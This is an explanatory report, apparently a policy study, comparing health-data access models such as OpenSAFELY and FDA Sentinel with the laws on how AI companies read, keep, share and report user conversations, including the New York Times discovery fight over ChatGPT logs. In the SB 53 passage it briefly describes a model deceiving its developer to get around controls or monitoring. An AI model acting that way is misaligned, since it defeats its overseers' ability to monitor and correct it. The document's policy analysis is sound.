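UK Biobank had its own research platform, but researchers could take participants' data off it, so in practice it offered little more protection than a download. It has since limited the size of the files researchers can export, according to the PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean for the Health*. A size limit makes it harder to remove the whole dataset but doesn't stop researchers from exporting a small file of sensitive records. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that UK Biobank expects to have an automated system for checking exports around the end of 2026.

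### The collapse of care.data

UK Biobank's participants volunteered, but in 2013 NHS England announced a programme called care.data that would collect data on nearly everyone in England. It would regularly copy coded records from GP practices into a central database, link them to hospital records and supply data to researchers, health planners and companies. Patients could opt out, but most would hear of the plan only through a leaflet posted to households in January 2014. The leaflet didn't mention care.data by name, and many people didn't remember receiving it.

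In the same weeks, newspapers reported that an earlier NHS body had sold hospital records to insurance actuaries. NHS England postponed the programme in February 2014 and closed it in July 2016. The government tried again in 2021 with a similar central collection of GP data, but paused it that summer after more than a million people opted out.

In both cases, people objected to a central copy of GP data that many organisations might use for purposes they couldn't foresee. The sale to the actuaries was a concrete example of such use. Neither plan failed because of a leak of the GP data.

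### OpenSAFELY

A team at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY in 2020 to study COVID-19. It uses GP records without making a new national copy, leaving them with the companies that already store them for GP practices. OpenSAFELY reports that the British Medical Association, the Royal College of General Practitioners and the privacy group medConfidential have all given it their full support, although they had objected to earlier plans for national analysis of GP data. The design probably explains much of this support. The pandemic also helped, because refusing would have delayed research on a disease that was killing thousands of people.

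Suppose the liver specialist wants to know whether English patients who take the arthritis drug develop liver disease more often than patients who take an older one. She needs approval from NHS England, and Clifton Rise Family Practice's *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, a notice to the practice's patients, states that she must also pass a course in handling such data safely. She then works through these steps:

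1. She writes a definition of the data she needs in ehrQL, OpenSAFELY's query language. It might select adults who started either drug after 2022, with the date of the first prescription and of any later liver diagnosis.
2. The software generates random dummy records in the same format. She writes her statistical program on her own computer and tests it on these invented patients.
3. When the program works, she asks the system to run it on the real records. It runs inside the secure environment, and she never sees a patient's record.
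4. The results stay on a secure server. She logs in to a remote desktop and reads them through a viewing tool called Airlock, which the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025) describes. (The Bennett Institute is the Oxford group behind OpenSAFELY.)
5. She asks to release the tables she wants to publish. A trained checker looks for anything that could identify someone, such as a cell that counts only two patients, and either approves the table or asks her to change it.

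The system also records every run on a public website, including what the program did, who requested it and when, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). A journalist could find out that the specialist had queried liver disease before she published anything about it, but might have to wait longer to see her program. Eli Holderness, an OpenSAFELY developer, told the software conference organiser GOTO that researchers don't have to make their code public until they publish a paper.

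In a more conventional secure research environment, researchers can look through de-identified records. According to a talk description published by NDC London, another software conference, such environments still rely on an honour system and don't publish the exact code behind a study. The description promotes OpenSAFELY, so it may overstate the difference. But a researcher who can scroll through records might recognise a neighbour, and checking outputs wouldn't prevent that.

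The main running cost is staff to check the outputs. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that reviewers timed 75 requests between August and October 2022. About 55% took less than ten minutes to check, and about 95% took less than half an hour. Researchers can wait much longer than that, because the service's target is to respond within seven days, according to the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). A researcher who finds a mistake in a released table has to correct the program, run it again and ask for another check.

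Dummy data also lack the oddities of real records. At a meeting summarised in the RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023), someone pointed out that patient data are messy and that researchers judge their quality by looking at individual events. For example, a researcher scrolling through the records might notice at once if some practices recorded a liver test in different units from others, but an OpenSAFELY user has to suspect the problem first and then write a program to count the strange values.

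OpenSAFELY's purpose has widened in the way privacy advocates predict. The government's 2020 directions permitted research related to COVID-19, and directions for a 2025 pilot allow research on any healthcare topic. But the records still stay in place, and NHS England must consult the two doctors' organisations before it adds data from other services.

### Sentinel

The FDA's Sentinel System also sends programs to the records, but these records belong to many separate organisations. In 2007 Congress required the agency to set up active surveillance of the products it regulates. *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* explains that the FDA had to persuade insurers and other data holders to join voluntarily, and that they kept almost complete control of their data. Sentinel's privacy protection therefore results partly from negotiation and partly from principle.

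The Sentinel Initiative's latest count, from October 2025, includes 138.7 million people whose records are still growing. Since 2000, Sentinel has included 405.0 million people with both medical and drug coverage for at least a day. That is more than the US population, partly because the system may count people again when they change insurers.

To find out whether the arthritis drug raises the risk of liver failure, the FDA and its data partners would take the following steps.

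1. Each data partner, such as an insurer, converts its billing data and any health records into the Sentinel Common Data Model, a fixed layout of tables and codes. It removes or masks details that directly identify patients, as the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains.
2. The partner runs a quality program that makes more than 900 checks, for example for missing values and for tables that contradict each other. Staff at the Sentinel Operations Center, a contractor that coordinates the network, then compare the results with the partner's previous update.
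3. The FDA designs the study. It chooses the drug, a comparison drug, the diagnosis codes that count as liver failure and the period after the first prescription in which to look for them.
4. The Operations Center turns the design into a program and sends it to the partners. Because all of them use the same layout, one program works everywhere.
5. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall and returns de-identified results. The Operations Center adds them up and gives the totals to the FDA, which has no direct access to the partners' data.

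Most results are counts and summary statistics, but the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) lists 11 analyses that used a tool for producing line lists of individual patients.

*Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* is a typical Sentinel study. It compared blood thinners using data from four national insurers and one state's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. The researchers didn't need the patients' consent or an ethics board's review, because the study was public health surveillance under the FDA's authority and used de-identified data. The analysis ran from December 2022 to August 2023, so getting answers can take months even when the data and programs are ready-made.

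Outsiders have limited access to the Sentinel Initiative, which has no mechanism for collaborations proposed by independent researchers. Companies, universities and non-profits can put questions to part of the network through a programme called IMEDS, which the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access to the Sentinel System's* describes. The FDA also publishes Sentinel's computer programs, study designs and results. Researchers can use these to check a study's method and try it on other data, but they can't simply rerun the study on the same patients.

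### Opening the charts

Insurance claims record what a doctor billed for, and a code for liver failure may reflect a suspicion that later tests ruled out. To learn how often the code is right, someone has to read the medical charts of patients whose claims include it. The Sentinel Initiative's *Development of a Chart Validation Table* calls information from charts the gold standard, but adds that reviewers can't read charts for every outcome or study.

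The data partner identifies which patients and hospitals the selected records belong to and requests the charts. Some care organisations can pull the charts themselves, while national insurers usually hire a company to collect them. Staff then black out identifying details, usually by hand, to turn each chart into a limited data set, which may keep dates but not names. After that, reviewers extract the relevant facts and clinicians decide whether the patient had the illness, so the people who judge the case mostly don't know the patient's name.

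*Sentinel Medical Chart Review Gap Analysis Public Report* (Kennedy, Lipowicz and colleagues, 2018) examined five such projects, most of which requested several hundred charts. Charts averaged 80 pages, and retrieval took up to 12 weeks. Between 65% and 81% of the cost went on contracts, finding the right hospital, and obtaining and redacting charts, before anyone extracted data for the study. Complying with each partner's privacy and legal rules was one of the main costs. The first round of redaction also missed some identifying details, which staff at the Operations Center had to remove.

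Many of the charts that researchers request never arrive. *Retrieving Medical Records Within FDA's Sentinel Distributed Network* (Winiecki, Garcia and colleagues, 2017) describes a project that asked 13 partners for the charts of 442 patients who might have had blood clots after an antibody treatment. Organisations that provide care as well as insurance retrieved 94% of their charts, but insurers, which had most of the patients, retrieved only 64%. Some hospitals refused because of legal or privacy concerns. In other cases, the partner couldn't trace the coded record back to a patient and provider, or the hospital had no record of the patient. If the missing charts differ from the others, the estimate of the code's accuracy will be wrong.

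### Questions that Sentinel cannot answer

Before the FDA orders a manufacturer to study a possible harm, it must determine whether Sentinel and the reports the agency receives would be enough. Between 2022 and 2024, it found Sentinel's main system insufficient for 134 safety concerns, 125 of which it had identified before approving the drug. The agency can require the company to study such concerns, but the answer then depends on the company and may take years.

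The Operations Center's assessment gives the reasons, leaving aside concerns about unexpected harms in pregnancy. A concern could have more than one:

- 60 needed structured clinical data, such as laboratory results, that claims lack.
- 43 involved a condition that the available medical codes couldn't identify well enough.
- 25 needed information from free text, such as a doctor's notes.
- 25 needed a longer period of observation, mostly because cancers take years to appear.
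- 21 needed a link to another source, such as causes of death or dental records.

Only three concerns failed because there were too few patients, so adding more people would help much less than adding more detail about each person. For eight concerns, the FDA wanted to study a rare brain infection. Researchers already had a method of finding cases of it in claims, with a positive predictive value of 90%, but the agency decided that this wasn't precise enough and that it needed either charts or a method tested on patients with multiple sclerosis.

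Privacy controls are only part of the reason the FDA lacks clinical detail. An insurer's claims would lack test results even if the FDA could read every line. Privacy matters more for linking data, because two organisations have to agree on how to match their records without revealing patients' identities. To get more detail, the FDA has built a smaller network that combines claims with health records. Its commercial part covers 21 million people, according to *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* (2024), so it has fewer patients for studying rare harms.

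### The tiers compared

| Tier | Who sees what | Main control | Safety question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports (AEMS, EudraVigilance's public level) | Anyone sees selected fields of each report | The agency withholds identifying details | Has anyone suspected this drug of this harm? |
| Downloaded extracts (EudraVigilance's academic level, UK Biobank before its 2026 restrictions) | Approved researchers see detailed records without names | A signed promise, which the data holder can't easily enforce | Do the cases share a pattern, such as a dose, an age group or another illness? |
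| Secure research environment (OpenSAFELY) | Approved researchers see results, and in conventional environments also de-identified records | Someone checks outputs before release; OpenSAFELY also logs every run publicly | Do people who take the drug suffer the harm more often than similar people who don't? |
| Distributed query (Sentinel) | The FDA sees combined results from many organisations | Each organisation runs the program on its own data | Does the drug raise the risk of a rare harm that billing codes can identify? |
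| Medical charts | The data partner or its contractor sees names; reviewers see redacted charts | Staff request charts only for selected cases | Did this patient really have the illness, and did it begin after the drug? |

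## What the law lets AI companies see, keep and report

An AI company holds its users' conversations, and few laws stop it from reading them. The law mainly limits whom the company may share them with, and has recently begun to require reports when something goes badly wrong. According to Ansari, the legal basis for monitoring how people use models is underdeveloped compared with the technology. Many of the current rules come from laws on email, hacking or social media.

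### Permission to read and keep

A provider's permission to look at user data usually starts with its contract with users. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, let the company use what people type to enforce its policies and keep its services safe. Users also agree not to do certain things, which gives the company a reason to check what they type. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five providers as they stood in November 2025. All five banned illegal activity, incitement to violence, endangering children and abuse of the platform itself. Only Anthropic and OpenAI specifically banned developing weapons. xAI had no specific ban on content that encourages suicide or eating disorders.

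Few people read such terms, so accepting them is a weak form of consent. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about their privacy, because people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

In Europe, the GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data, and a clause in the contract is not enough. For safety monitoring, the most likely basis is "legitimate interests", in Article 6(1)(f). The company must then identify a genuine interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and check that users' rights don't outweigh it. The GDPR's recitals give fraud prevention and network security as examples, so looking for stolen accounts is easy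 to justify. Scanning everyone's chats for signs of distress is harder to justify, especially if a less intrusive check would work. Users can also object, and the company must then show compelling grounds to continue.

Health data are a bigger problem, because legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one batch and can't separate them, Article 9 covers the whole batch if it contains even one sensitive item. A chat log looks much like such a batch. The exemption that lets drug regulators use health data mentions medicines and medical devices, and most chatbots are neither.

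### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main US law on handing over private messages. According to *Chapter 121*, the law firm Combs Waterkotte's copy of the Act, a provider may authorise access to messages stored on its own service but may not knowingly divulge their contents to any other person or organisation. The Act therefore restricts sharing messages but not monitoring them inside the company.

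It has several exceptions, but none for research. A provider can disclose messages with the user's consent or to protect its own rights or property. It can also give them to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider doesn't have to use this emergency exception, and that discretion became a public issue after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

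Whether any of this applies to chatbots depends on two definitions. An "electronic communication service" lets users send or receive messages, and a "remote computing service" offers storage or processing to the public. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision directly addressing whether a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot counts as a protected communication.

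Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that this law covers chatbots. For more than 20 years, courts have readily treated messages between a person and a website as electronic communications. They have also treated search queries as "contents", so prompts and the model's answers should qualify too. A panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably fall under both definitions. An article in Lawfare adds that Congress deliberately wrote broad definitions so that the Act would outlast the technology of 1986.

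Federal agents seem to share this view. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot Grok. This is weak evidence, as Pfefferkorn admits, because the Homeland Security agent may have copied a template for email warrants and the FBI's warrant is sealed.

The best counterargument is in the Act's wording, which protects data held by a remote computing service only if the provider isn't authorised to look at the contents for purposes other than storage or processing. Many AI companies reserve the right to do so, for instance to train new models. In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act, and the state's supreme court then agreed to review the case. Under this interpretation, a company that reads its users' chats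 for its own purposes weakens the chats' protection against disclosure to others, and reading them for safety might have the same effect.

If the Act covers chatbots, a company can't give outsiders the text of conversations without the users' consent, even for a study of suicide. HIPAA, by contrast, lets a hospital share records for research under set conditions. The Act also has no rule on de-identified text. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, it wouldn't stop a company from passing chats to the police without a warrant, and users would have to rely on the company's promises and other privacy laws for protection. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the same definitions shape US foreign-intelligence surveillance law, so a company covered by the Act may also face more demands from the government.

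### Duties to report

The oldest reporting duty that affects AI companies concerns child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires a provider that learns of what appears to be such material to report it, as soon as reasonably possible, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse. The provider decides how much to include in the report and may attach the complete conversation. It must then preserve the report's contents for a year.

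The law expressly does not require providers to search for the material. If it did, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government, and government searches generally need a warrant. The duty to report also applies to the same two kinds of service as the Stored Communications Act, so an AI company not bound by that Act's limits on disclosure would have a good argument that it has no duty to report either, although OpenAI and other large developers report anyway.

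The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on incidents. The first, in Article 73, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and usually doesn't apply to general-purpose chatbots. Providers must report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

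The second set covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Since August 2025 their makers have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, sets out the details. It gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches and otherwise uses much the same deadlines as Article 73. Signatories also agree to monitor their models after release, with methods such as user feedback, reporting channels and bug bounties.

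California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
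- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Unusually, the fourth kind requires no harm. The EU's definition leaves out near misses, although Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version set a much higher threshold of harm, at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or a billion dollars in damage, but also counted certain events that showed an increased risk of such harm. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time and from 2028 will also require annual independent audits of large developers.

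| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | What it means for conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting of child sexual abuse material | The provider learns of apparent material | As soon as reasonably possible | The provider may attach them but need not search them |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Report on the event |
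| EU code of practice | A serious incident with a model that poses systemic risk | 2 to 15 days | Report on the event; monitoring required, but mostly by methods of the company's choice |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report on the event |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | Report on the event |

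None of these laws gives a regulator routine access to conversations. They also rely on companies to find incidents, so a company that monitors less has fewer to report.

EU and California law differ widely on which incidents count as serious. Suppose a man kills himself after months of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged his delusions. In the EU this could be a serious incident, because the definition includes a death to which the system led "directly or indirectly". In California it almost certainly isn't one, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These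 reports may not contain personal information, and the referral counts won't show what happened to the users afterward.

### How a copyright case opened ChatGPT's logs

The largest known transfer of AI conversations to outsiders so far has come from a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted OpenAI's logs so they could show how often ChatGPT had reproduced or drawn on their articles.

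OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, in The New York Times' lawsuit against the company, New York magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered free and paid consumer accounts, small-team accounts and most business software that connects to the models, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI put the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. The preserved data included deleted conversations from millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

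OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, most of them obscure news sites.

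OpenAI and the publishers suing it argued over how many conversations the publishers could see. The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million de-identified conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that these were a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

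In October 2025 OpenAI changed its mind and proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang refused and ordered it to produce all 20 million. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) shows that she soon extended the order to the authors suing in a parallel class action. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. As Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains, the court reasoned that:

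- chats that don't reproduce any articles are still relevant, because they could support OpenAI's defence of fair use;
- three safeguards adequately protected users, namely the small sample, the de-identification and a protective order limiting what the parties could do with the data;
- no authority required the judge to choose the least burdensome method;
- users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government secretly taps.

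Stein was reviewing Wang's decision, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard is lenient, so the ruling doesn't mean that every court must order as much. But according to OpenAI, Wang had also relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case, which suggests that one company's concession can quickly become a reason to order disclosure from another.

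De-identification then removed too much. In a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say the company delivered the sample in December 2025 with over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang calculated that this was more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in March Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as "recently discovered" and anonymous.

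The publishers also make more serious allegations in the motion. They say OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample as a result. They also say it told the court it couldn't search its logs when it had already built tools to do so and held 78 million de-identified chats. OpenAI says it has complied with its obligations to produce the chats. Wang told the two sides to propose a schedule for their arguments, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), and no ruling on the motion has been reported.

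By OpenAI's account, the conversations helped its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October brief in which the company's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. In early November they were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

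The case shows that a court can suspend a company's deletion policy, so the policy seems less like a guarantee. This is a drawback of retaining chats for safety, and the users it affects can do little about it.

The copyright case also weakens the argument that sharing conversations with researchers is impractical. An OpenAI engineer estimated that de-identifying 20 million chats would take three to four weeks, with one person spending a fifth of their time on it. The company then made the chats available under controls meant to stop the publishers from copying or printing material that wasn't directly relevant. The publishers' lawyers thus got a level of access that safety researchers have been asking for. Moore's team, by comparison, had to recruit 19 users one by one. But the 19 billion redactions also show that a company can produce data that counts as "de-identified" and is still unusable.

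Police can request conversations too, and they may next use "reverse" warrants to find out who typed a particular prompt. Pfefferkorn infers from the Homeland Security case that OpenAI could probably answer such a request. She compares reverse warrants with warrants to identify phones that were near a crime, which grew to over a quarter of all US warrants Google received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. An AI company could similarly change how it stores prompts, but it would then be unable to trace an attack across accounts.

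### A privilege for AI conversations

During the dispute over the logs, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an "AI privilege" that would treat talking to an AI like talking to a doctor or lawyer. According to Colorado Lawyer, he noted that people use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, although no such confidentiality protects what they tell it.

The law protects some chats. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a district judge held that prompts written by the plaintiffs' lawyers were protected work product because they revealed the lawyers' thinking. The protection did not cover prompts that the plaintiffs had used in their complaint. A client who consults a chatbot alone has a weaker claim. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer and partly because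 Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data.

Critics object that a privilege protects a relationship with someone who owes professional duties. A therapist who breaks a confidence can lose their licence, and in many US states must act if a patient threatens to kill someone. A chatbot owes no such duties, and its maker has commercial interests in the conversation. A broad privilege would also help the company that proposed it by keeping logs away from people who are suing it.

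The objection about self-interest is fair, but the privilege could belong to the user. A bereaved family might then waive it and use the chats against the company, while a newspaper with a copyright claim could not get them. Monitoring is a harder problem, because courts usually treat a conversation as privileged only if it is confidential, and one that the company's staff may read is not obviously confidential. Legislators would have to state that safety review doesn't destroy the privilege, and decide what a reviewer who finds a threat should do.

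### Protection for sharing and outside research

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical signs of an attack, with each other or the government. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. An AI company that catches hackers using its model could probably share their network addresses and methods under this law, but not a pattern of conversations that precedes suicide. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November only until the end of January 2026. A company therefore has to check whether the Act is in force before relying on it.

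Outside researchers often have to break a provider's rules to test its model for dangerous behaviour. All five providers that Davidson and colleagues studied restrict abuse of the platform, which often includes getting around guardrails. OpenAI also forbids using its services to predict from a person's traits or profile alone whether they will commit a crime. A researcher testing whether the model makes such predictions unfairly has to guess whether the ban applies.

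In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies protect researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbor) or take away their accounts (a technical safe harbor). Hundreds of researchers and others signed a letter in support.

Supporters then asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks. The Office declined in October 2024, finding that the main obstacles lay elsewhere, such as in companies' terms of service. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. For example, evaluators may not deliberately misuse confidential user data, and if they come across such data, they must collect no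 more than necessary and delete it as soon as the law allows. The code comes closest so far to what Longpre's team wanted, although it protects evaluators without giving them access to users' conversations.

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) proposes two legal safe harbors to give researchers access to users' conversations with AI. The first would let users donate their chats and protect researchers who build tools for this, even without the company's authorisation. Donation raises few privacy concerns but produces a skewed sample, because people with the interest and skill to donate may differ from other users. The second would let companies test ways of sharing logs with researchers without facing legal penalties. This would be a bigger step, because it would put at risk the conversations of users who haven't chosen to share them.

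Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act can force very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly EU users, to give vetted researchers access to non-public data. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure, and they may use the data only to study systemic risks and the measures against those risks. A national regulator must approve each request. The procedure began operating in October 2025 and closely resembles the permit system of the European Health Data Space.

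Whether it covers chatbots depends on how the Commission classifies them. The duties apply only after the Commission designates a service, however large its audience. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began to assess whether to designate it. A designation limited to search might still leave out the long personal conversations that matter most for research on distress. Chatbots inside a designated platform are already covered. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into how X, which it had designated in 2023, had deployed Grok.

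### The medical rules beside the AI ones

| In medicine | Nearest rule for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital may send a patient's details to the regulator or manufacturer for product safety | The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception, if the Act applies | A way to share conversations for safety when nobody is in immediate danger |
| A public agency, the FDA, receives reports of individual cases | California's emergency office, New York State and the EU's AI Office receive incident reports | In the US, reports of harm to one user; in general, a database that outsiders can search |
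| The regulator withholds names, and a privilege covers a hospital's analysis of its own mistakes | SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law | A privilege for the company's internal analysis |
| A drug company may deny that a report admits fault | SB 53 has no such clause | The clause itself |

The first gap matters most for users' privacy because an exemption can also set limits, as HIPAA's product-safety clause does. AI companies usually reserve broader rights in their terms than that clause gives. A similar clause for AI could let a company send a de-identified transcript to a regulator after a suspected suicide and forbid its use for marketing or training.

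The last gap is the cheapest to close. A sentence in each state's law would do it, and it wouldn't prevent anyone from suing.

### Would protection increase reporting?

Companies have a reason to keep quiet if a report can become evidence against them. Supporters of a reporting safe harbor conclude that protection would bring more reports, and their best evidence comes from aviation. US pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA has run since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and it was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year before a 2001 law made reporting confidential and free of punishment, and more than 900 in the first year after it.

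The Danish law also made reporting compulsory, so its results can't be credited to legal protection alone. In the US, legal protection alone has not been enough to get many hospitals to take part. The privilege for analyses that hospitals send to patient safety organisations dates from 2005, but only 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation when the US health department's inspector general surveyed them for a 2019 report.

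The opposing worry is that a company could release a model carelessly, report the deaths and claim immunity. Aviation is a poor guide because its protection mostly covers individuals, who rarely profit from their mistakes and may die from them. An AI company can profit from releasing a model too early, and the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few things that discourages it from doing so. Immunity for the harm itself would weaken that threat, and nothing in the aviation or hospital record suggests that reporting depends on such immunity.

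Drug law requires manufacturers to report without giving them immunity. A manufacturer can deny fault, but the patient can still sue. The hospital privilege similarly protects the analysis of a mistake but not the patient's chart. An AI law on the same pattern would protect the incident report and perhaps the company's internal review, but the injured user could still get the conversations if the company still had them.

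## Keeping raw conversations to detect misuse

The type of customer largely determines whether an AI company still has a conversation when a family, a regulator or its own safety team wants it. Companies keep consumers' chats the longest. Large businesses can often arrange for the provider to keep almost nothing, and in 2026 they fought to preserve that arrangement for the most capable models.

### Ordinary practice

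Chat apps store conversations because people want to come back to them. A ChatGPT conversation normally stays in the user's account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days. Companies can keep a conversation longer if a safety system has flagged it. In 2025, Anthropic's stated limits for flagged consumer chats were two years for the text and seven years for its classifiers' scores, so a record that someone had once looked suspicious could remain for five years after the conversation itself was deleted.

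Businesses mostly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. OpenAI logs this traffic to detect abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. It doesn't train models on API data unless the customer opts in.

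People at these companies read some conversations after they are flagged and others for different reasons. In Project Lily, which came to light in September 2026, contractors for OpenAI reviewed de-identified ChatGPT conversations to evaluate its models. This was not misuse detection, although the people who wrote the chats may feel just as exposed. The two kinds of review need different safeguards because someone judging the quality of an answer never needs to know who asked the question, while a misuse reviewer may have to suspend the user's account.

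### What zero data retention leaves behind

Zero data retention (ZDR) is the main exception to these practices. OpenAI must approve each customer for it and makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its own users follow the rules. Convective, a consultancy, argues in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* that ZDR combines several promises, each with its own conditions. For example, the promise that OpenAI's personnel won't review the content doesn't stop its software from processing it.

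OpenAI excludes its tools for saved conversations, fine-tuning and batch jobs from zero data retention (ZDR) because each has to hold data between requests. Even with ZDR on, a cache that speeds up repeated prompts can hold encrypted data derived from them for up to 24 hours. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's owner applies its own retention rules. OpenAI also scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags so that a person can check them.

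Anthropic makes exceptions for legal duties and for fighting misuse. Under zero data retention, it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, but not the prompts or answers that produced them. It can therefore notice that one account has triggered fifty warnings in a week. But it can't re-examine requests that looked harmless when they arrived, which are the ones that matter when an attack is split into innocent-looking steps.

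ZDR also depends on how a customer reaches the model. Under the Claude for Enterprise plan, Anthropic's ZDR for its coding agent, Claude Code, applies only on Anthropic's own platform. A company that runs the same agent through Amazon, Google or Microsoft has to check that provider's terms.

### Thirty days for the most capable models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its new Mythos-class models and began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The first two were Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under the policy, including Fable 5.2.

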